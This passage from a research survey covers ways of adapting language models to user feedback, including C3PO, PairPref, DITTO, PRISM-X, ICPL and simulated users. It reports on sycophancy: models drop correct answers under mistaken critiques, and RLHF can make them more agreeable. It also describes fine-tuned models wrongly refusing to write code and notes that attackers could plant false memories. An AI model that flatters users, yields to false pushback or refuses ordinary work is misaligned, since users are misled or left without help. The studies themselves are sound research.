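For each in-scope request, the model writes its usual answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one, so nobody has to label any pairs. For the other requests, the software stores only the model's usual answers. Training then minimises

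loss = DPO loss on the in-scope pairs + λ₁ × (−log P(usual answer)) on out-of-scope requests + λ₂ × (−log P(usual answer)) on near-scope requests

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects existing behaviour.

The first term does more than teach the model to copy its revisions. Stephan and colleagues show that, for pairs made this way, the ideal result of DPO is

new probability ∝ (P(answer) when revising / P(answer) originally^(1 − β))^(1/β)

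With β at 1, the trained model answers as the revising model would, as in context distillation. With a smaller β, it also avoids answers typical of the original model. Suppose the revising model gives two answers a probability of 0.2 each, while the original model gives them 0.1 and 0.4. With β at 0.5, the trained model is four times as likely to give the first answer as the second. This effect comes from the rejected answers, and training on demonstrations alone would not produce it.

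Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. They compared each new answer with the model's original one. In the table, higher scores for following the feedback are better. Spill-over is the average size of the change, in either direction, on requests where the feedback doesn't apply, so lower is better.

| Method | Following the feedback | Spill-over |
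|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Context distillation on in-scope requests | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, with training to keep other answers unchanged | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompted model followed the feedback best where it applied, but also used it where it didn't, even though the prompt said to use it only where relevant. The C3PO model followed the feedback somewhat less well but misapplied it much less. Training with DPO only on pairs where the feedback applied led to as much misapplication as prompting did, so fine-tuning doesn't keep feedback within its scope unless the training data includes requests where nothing should change.

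The comparison favours C3PO somewhat, because the in-scope and near-scope test requests came from the same GPT-4 categories as its training requests. GPT-4 also judged most of the answers. In a smaller test, Stephan and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each of two pieces of feedback, then summed the sets. Across ten such combinations, the model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as it followed each alone.

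### The same preference in two situations

In C3PO's data, the request itself usually shows whether the feedback applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) makes the judgment harder by keeping the request the same and changing the circumstances. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. The model should apply the preference in one situation of each pair and set it aside in the other. The prompt contains the preference as a stored memory, alongside 15 others. The user describes a situation, talks about other things for a while and then makes the request.

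One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In the first situation, the user has enough credit for any coffee. In the second, the user's wristband holds only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply in both situations when given four to pick from. When it wrote its own answer for the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

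The table gives results for all eight models as percentages of pairs. A pair counts as a success only if the model handles both situations appropriately.

| Model | Success when choosing a reply | Success when writing | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
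| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

When writing, the models succeeded on only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, mostly because they used the preference both times. This happened almost as often on pairs where the same model had chosen the right replies. The four replies may have helped by showing the model that it could set the preference aside.

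The scoring is strict, which explains some of the low figures. An answer fails if it relies on the preference, even implicitly, in the wrong situation. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities. Some of the verdicts are debatable, since a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait. Two annotators agreed almost completely on when the preference should apply in a sample of 200 revised pairs, but a language model judged the written answers.

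Cutting the 16 memories to five related ones didn't consistently help models choose replies, so clutter in the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true but not apply, did help. With it, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%. GPT-6 Astra's success rate when writing answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, though it still used the preference in both answers for 54% of pairs. The instruction also made seven of the eight models choose the preference less often when it did apply.

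### Giving in to wrong critiques

A model that gives in to a mistaken critique will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers count this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for this form separately from two others, echoing a user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT solved problems correctly and was then given invalid, often absurd critiques of its answers. The critiques misled it on 22% to over 70% of the problems, depending on the benchmark.

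The newest models resist mistaken pushback much better, but unevenly. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to a problem in statics, the mechanics of structures at rest, along with a question that firmly stated the work was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work 96.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.5%. The clearest failures are on problems that a model had already solved by itself, where Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution 1.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5%.

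Whether a model gives in to a wrong critique also depends on how the user presents it. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a 2025 study found that models gave in more often when an objection came as the next message in a conversation than when it was shown side by side with the original answer. Detailed reasoning made an objection more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed models more than formal critiques. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models misleading justifications written by other models, and the highly vulnerable models included strong reasoners such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

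Models can notice that feedback misstates their choice and still change that choice under pressure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models choose between two answers and explain why, then thanked each model for preferring the answer it had rejected. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But when Wu described the choice correctly and pressed the model to change it, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. These were judgments of taste with no certain answer, so changing sides was less of a failure than abandoning a correct proof.

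Four of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution significantly more often when their first reply contained only a choice, without written reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A comparison in a conversation may therefore be easier to misread later if it comes without an explanation.

Teaching a model to stand firm can go too far, because many critiques are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures two things:

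- unsupported yielding: the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after pushback with no new information
- rational updating: the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after seeing relevant evidence

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then abandons 20 of those answers and corrects 15 of its 20 wrong ones, the rates are 25% (20 of 80) and 75% (15 of 20). A model that never changed an answer would score 0% on both.

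A challenge can be useful even if it gives no reason to think the answer is wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that how much a model may write before answering again affects how many correct answers it abandons relative to how many wrong ones it corrects. If the model has room to reason, it can respond to the challenge by checking its work. Tests that demand an immediate answer may therefore exaggerate the harm that challenges do.

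### Whether training makes models more obedient

Training on comparisons can make models more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring ones. This condition is realistic, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* recounts that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices in Anthropic's preference data. For example, if a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and the reward model gives each agreeing answer one point more than each correcting one, then a model that fully optimizes the RLHF objective with β at 1 agrees 54% of the time.

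Training on critiques could have a similar effect for a different reason. If every critique in the training data is right, the model can learn to accept critiques without checking them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar example, in which the training data contains arithmetic problems where the user supplies the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on such data also learn to confirm users' wrong answers. The users supply answers rather than critiques, so the parallel is only suggestive.

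Developers often filter out bad critiques before training. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revises its answer using a weaker model's critique. The software keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric check. This stops the strong model from learning the critic's mistakes, but it also removes every case where the model should reject the critique. A developer could include some wrong critiques on purpose and train the model to keep its answer, much as C3PO trains a model to leave near-scope answers alone. *Room to Reconsider* cites earlier work that reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning on synthetic data.

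It is less clear how much irrelevant critiques harm training. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained three versions of a model on the same problems and answers, one with relevant critiques, one with critiques of other problems, and one with a fixed sentence in place of the critiques. All three scored between 85.5% and 85.7% on school arithmetic. The model scored 85.3% before this training, so the test left almost no room for a difference.

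Feedback stored for later prompts can cause lasting errors even if the model is never trained on it. Tayal and colleagues warn that bad or outdated memories keep misleading a model in new conversations, and that an attacker could plant them. Users can delete these memories only if they know about them.

Wrong comparisons are harder to spot than wrong critiques, because a label doesn't include a reason that someone could check. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of answers and then justified their choices. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that only the rejected answer contained. This suggests that asking people to review their choices would catch few swapped labels, though the experiment doesn't show how often real datasets contain them.

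Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on data with some of the labels swapped at random. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the usual check, hardly changed at first, falling by less than a point with 10% of the labels swapped.

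When half of the labels were swapped, they contained no information, and picking the best of 64 answers with the reward model worked no better than picking one at random. The reward model's own scores still rose with more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement, as with the over-optimised graders in Ye and Benton's experiments. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact.

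## Evidence from users

Language models judged most of the answers in the experiments so far. Some studies, such as Chain of Hindsight, used hired labellers, but they were comparing answers to other people's requests. Fewer studies have collected feedback from the people a model is meant to serve, or checked the results with them.

### A handful of the user's own texts

Users who can't explain what is wrong with a model's emails can still supply a few they wrote themselves. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method that turns fewer than ten such demonstrations into a large set of preference pairs. Nobody has to judge the pairs, because DITTO treats the user's text as better than anything the model writes.

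1. Software briefly fine-tunes the model on the user's texts.
2. The model writes several answers of its own to the same requests.
3. DPO training makes the user's texts more likely and the model's answers less likely.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and training continues with these added.

In 70% of the training pairs, the rejected answer comes from the latest version of the model, and in another 20% from an earlier version. In the remaining 10%, a later version's answer is preferred to an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model improves as it trains. In one test, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its answers at the start instead of throughout training.

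Shaikh and colleagues used texts by 20 authors as a benchmark and trained Mistral-7B on seven texts from each. GPT-4 then judged which of two methods had produced writing closer to another text by the same author.

They also recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students with experience of prompting. Each participant chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two emails for each of two tasks. For the other two tasks, participants compared emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each email. The table gives each method's win rate against all the others in the same test.

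| Method | News articles (GPT-4 as judge) | Emails and blogs (GPT-4 as judge) | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 82.5% | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 73.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 53.7% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the request | 19.4% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

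DITTO and ordinary fine-tuning used the same four emails per person, so the 13-point gap between them suggests that contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own answers helps. Gao and Das similarly found that a model's default answers worked well as the bad examples in prompts. The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to interpret because both the model and the method differ.

The prompts participants wrote worked slightly less well than their four emails, so showing a style may be easier than describing it. But many of those emails began as GPT-4 drafts, and participants changed nearly half of the text.

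One of the researchers also judged 500 pairs of answers, to see whether comparisons could replace demonstrations. Training on pairs from the original Mistral gave no improvement, while DITTO worked with four demonstrations. If every draft is far from what the user wants, choosing the better one provides little information about what a good email looks like. Pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations were more useful, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 of them. That figure is only a rough guide, because all the judgments came from one person who had helped invent the method.

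Training with DITTO also had a side effect. The models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by turning off the added weights for unrelated requests.

### Prompting and fine-tuning judged by the same people

The largest test of both routes with real users is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbots' answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

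- Llama 3.1 8B in its standard chat version
- the same model, fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's comparisons
- the same model, fine-tuned on everyone's comparisons while also learning a short list of numbers for each person, which software places before that person's requests
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt, either demographic details alone or with a summary of their stated preferences and past ratings

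After seeing one answer from each model, people chose the individually fine-tuned model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled comparisons 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the two fine-tuned models 5.8 and 4.3 points above the standard model on a 100-point scale, and the prompted model 3.6 points below it. The descriptions in the prompt therefore seem to have made the model's responses worse.

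Much of the difference between the models was due to the length of their answers. First answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted models and 355 from the fine-tuned models, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After an adjustment for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the standard one in people's choices and rankings, but the individually fine-tuned model still did better.

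Kirk and colleagues point out that they used small models and hadn't optimised the prompts. The prompts also described the person's preferences instead of showing the comparisons. The result is therefore evidence against describing a user to a small model, but weaker evidence about putting preference pairs in a current model's prompt.

Most of the gain came from training on everyone's comparisons, and tailoring to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Fine-tuning also raised the models' sycophancy, as graded by another model, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people rated more sycophantic answers higher. Asking users directly therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy, since they may like it in a short conversation.

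### Picking the best and worst robot video

Comparisons can also guide a model that writes code. In-Context Preference Learning, by Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, uses them to train simulated robots:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes six reward functions, which are short programs that score a robot's movements.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a robot with each program.
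3. A person watches six videos of the results and picks the best and the worst.
4. Software puts the code behind both into the prompt, with data on how training went, and the model writes six new programs.

After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. Training changes the robots' controllers but not the language model's weights.

Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons. Each of the five rounds takes nine, with five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five. The final choice takes four more. On seven harder tasks, the method did better with 49 comparisons than standard methods that learned a reward model from scratch did with up to 15,000. Yu and colleagues describe the reduction as at least 30-fold.

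However, a program made all those choices, using the task's official score. Much of the saving also came from what the language model already knew. With no feedback, its best programs beat the standard methods on six of the seven tasks and nearly tied on the seventh. The rejected code did not clearly help either. When the prompt left out the training history, adding the worst program to the best one raised the score on three tasks and lowered it on four.

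Seven volunteers then took part in trials with real choices, five of them on standard tasks. Their feedback improved scores by an average of 18.4% over no feedback, compared with 27.4% for the simulated choices. Most of the 18.4% comes from one task, flying a quadcopter, where the change was much smaller than the variation between runs. The other four tasks improved by about 9% on average. The human trials also used GPT-4o, while the no-feedback scores match those from the earlier experiments with GPT-4, so the newer model may explain part of the gain. No volunteers tried the standard methods, so the trials don't measure how many human judgments the method saves.

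The other two volunteers worked on a task with no official score, making a humanoid robot jump like a person. In the first round, one volunteer passed over a robot that got off the ground by lifting one leg first and picked one that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Selecting by a simple measure such as height would have ruled out that video. By the later rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. In *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, 17 of 20 new volunteers preferred the resulting jump to one developed without feedback.

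### Feedback nobody asked for

Users often react to an answer in their next message, for example by correcting it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 models. They read 300 conversations and kept the 223 that were in English and not offensive. In 77 of these, users gave explicit feedback, 101 times in all:

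| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Pointed out a mistake and how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out a mistake without a correction | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

To find more, they gave a language model definitions of the five types and had it quote any matching words. It found 58 of the 101 cases but also marked 76 other passages, although some were debatable. Running it on the whole collection produced about 174,000 examples.

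Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small base models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the base models' in 69% to 81.5% of cases. But base models improve after training on almost any chat. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model beat its base version 75% of the time after training on random conversations and 78% of the time after training on the same number of praised answers. Further training that included complaints raised this to 79%, so the feedback itself added only a few percentage points.

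Praise can be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering when they should have refused.

They then tested whether the content of complaints helps. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers that users had complained about, either after reading the complaint or from the original request alone. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on rewrites from two collections of conversations. On MT-Bench, which has short questions, using the complaints improved results in three of four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed, using them worsened results in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them.

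A complaint often reveals a wish that wasn't in the request. For example, a user might ask for a plot and then ask for the y-axis to be labelled. Training a model to label the axis in its first response teaches it to guess at unstated wishes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this makes models follow detailed instructions less closely. Using the complaint only to revise the plot in that conversation doesn't have this effect.

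Filtering the training data may help. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite an answer after reading the user's reply, then pairs the rewrite with the original as preference data. A reward model removes pairs in which the rewrite seems worse. During training, the prompt also includes a summary of the user's past conversations. The resulting models beat several baselines at personalisation and following instructions, and a study with human judges showed the same trends. Before training, however, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the conversations with Llama's, so the users had been complaining about different answers from the ones the model learned to improve.

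The self-distillation method from Kleine Buening and colleagues may need less filtering. If the user moves on to a new question, including that message in the prompt hardly changes the probabilities of the previous answer's tokens, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

### Edits

Users who correct a draft provide several kinds of feedback at once. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the edited text as a demonstration, as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original draft, and as a source of rewards, since a draft that needs fewer changes is presumably better.

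Edits can also contain information the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to a commercial system's draft notes from 30,000 medical appointments. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the model's input, such as an observation the clinician hadn't recorded. A model trained on such edits may learn to invent details. If a user adds "I'll be in Leeds that weekend" to the invitation note, the model could learn to add trips that users never mentioned.

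Jeong and colleagues tested this with hospital summaries. Because real edits are confidential, they had a language model make the edits, guided by clinicians' summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but added unsupported content. Removing edits that were unsupported or matters of personal style before training kept much of the improvement and largely avoided this problem.

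### What simulated users can stand in for

Real users are slow and expensive to study, so many researchers simulate them with a language model. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) did this for a mathematics tutor with six fixed prompts, including a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a patient coach. For each of 24 questions, software picks two of the prompts, and the simulated student chooses between the resulting answers. The software learns from these choices and from those of earlier students. It doesn't change the tutor's weights or show it the comparisons.

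On the study's scale, random pairs of prompts score 0 and always showing a student's two favourite answers scores 100. With new students and topics, the method scored 44 to 48, compared with only 27 to 30 when the software had to learn about each student from scratch. Other students' choices therefore made each new student's clicks more useful.

GPT-6 Luna played every student from a written profile, and its choices served as both the feedback and the basis for the scores. As a check, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons by predicting what the student in the profile would like. Luna agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, while they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This suggests that Luna interprets profiles much as people do, but it doesn't show that real students would make the same choices.

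Simulated students also can't show whether anyone learns more mathematics. A real student might prefer the concise cheat sheet but learn more from the Socratic guide. Puech and colleagues say they measured neither human satisfaction nor learning. Their simulation also keeps each student's preferences fixed for the whole session, while a real student could get tired or stop choosing carefully.

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in their experiment and compared these simulated users with the real ones. Simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall. Those that read people's actual conversations swapped the top two, putting the individually fine-tuned model, which people had narrowly ranked first, in second place. Both kinds were much less accurate about individuals. The first kind picked the same favourite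 as their human counterparts 32.3% of the time and the second 40.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Order also strongly influenced the simulated users. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%.

Newer models still react differently from people when they play the user. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. A sycophancy test with Luna as the user would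 therefore pressure a model mainly when the model is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges more like people do, but objected far more often overall.

Simulated feedback can also be too positive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service-style tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the people did, and agents appeared more successful with simulators than they were with people. Simulated users can help researchers compare methods cheaply, but they are a poor source of realistic complaints or of a particular person's preferences.

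### Whose preferences, and how much work

Real feedback also comes from particular groups. Many of DITTO's testers were PhD students. Many people in the LMSYS collection were there to test chatbots. WildChat, the other large collection, gave users free ChatGPT access in return for sharing their conversations. Kirk and colleagues recruited more widely, but their sample still leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

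Pooling feedback can hide disagreement even within one group. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. About 50% seemed to want full, informative answers and 36% concise ones. Training one model on everyone's comparisons could push it towards longer answers, and the user who wants two-sentence notes would have to ask for them in the prompt.

Preferences seem stable enough to be worth storing. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still applied. A stable preference can still be wrong for a particular situation, as the PairPref tests showed.

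Clicking takes less effort than writing a critique, but reading the text first can take longer than either. In Jeong and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners needed 22.5 hours for 75 assessments of single edits, or 18 minutes each, although they only had to choose from fixed answers. For long documents like these, adding a sentence of explanation would take little extra time. For two short invitation notes, writing the critique could easily take longer than reading both. None of these studies timed the same people giving both kinds of feedback, so they can't show how much improvement users get for each minute they spend.

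Users write critiques without being asked when they want a better answer. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages were new attempts that included feedback, averaging 272 characters, while only 1.25% were praise. A developer who relies on these messages will therefore learn mostly about failures, and only from users who kept trying.

Collecting feedback this way takes no extra work from users, but they may not welcome it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalising a model. Methods that ask for ratings or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while those that infer preferences from other data averaged 53. Participants found personalisation based on their chat history useful, but rated it lower on how much control it left them.
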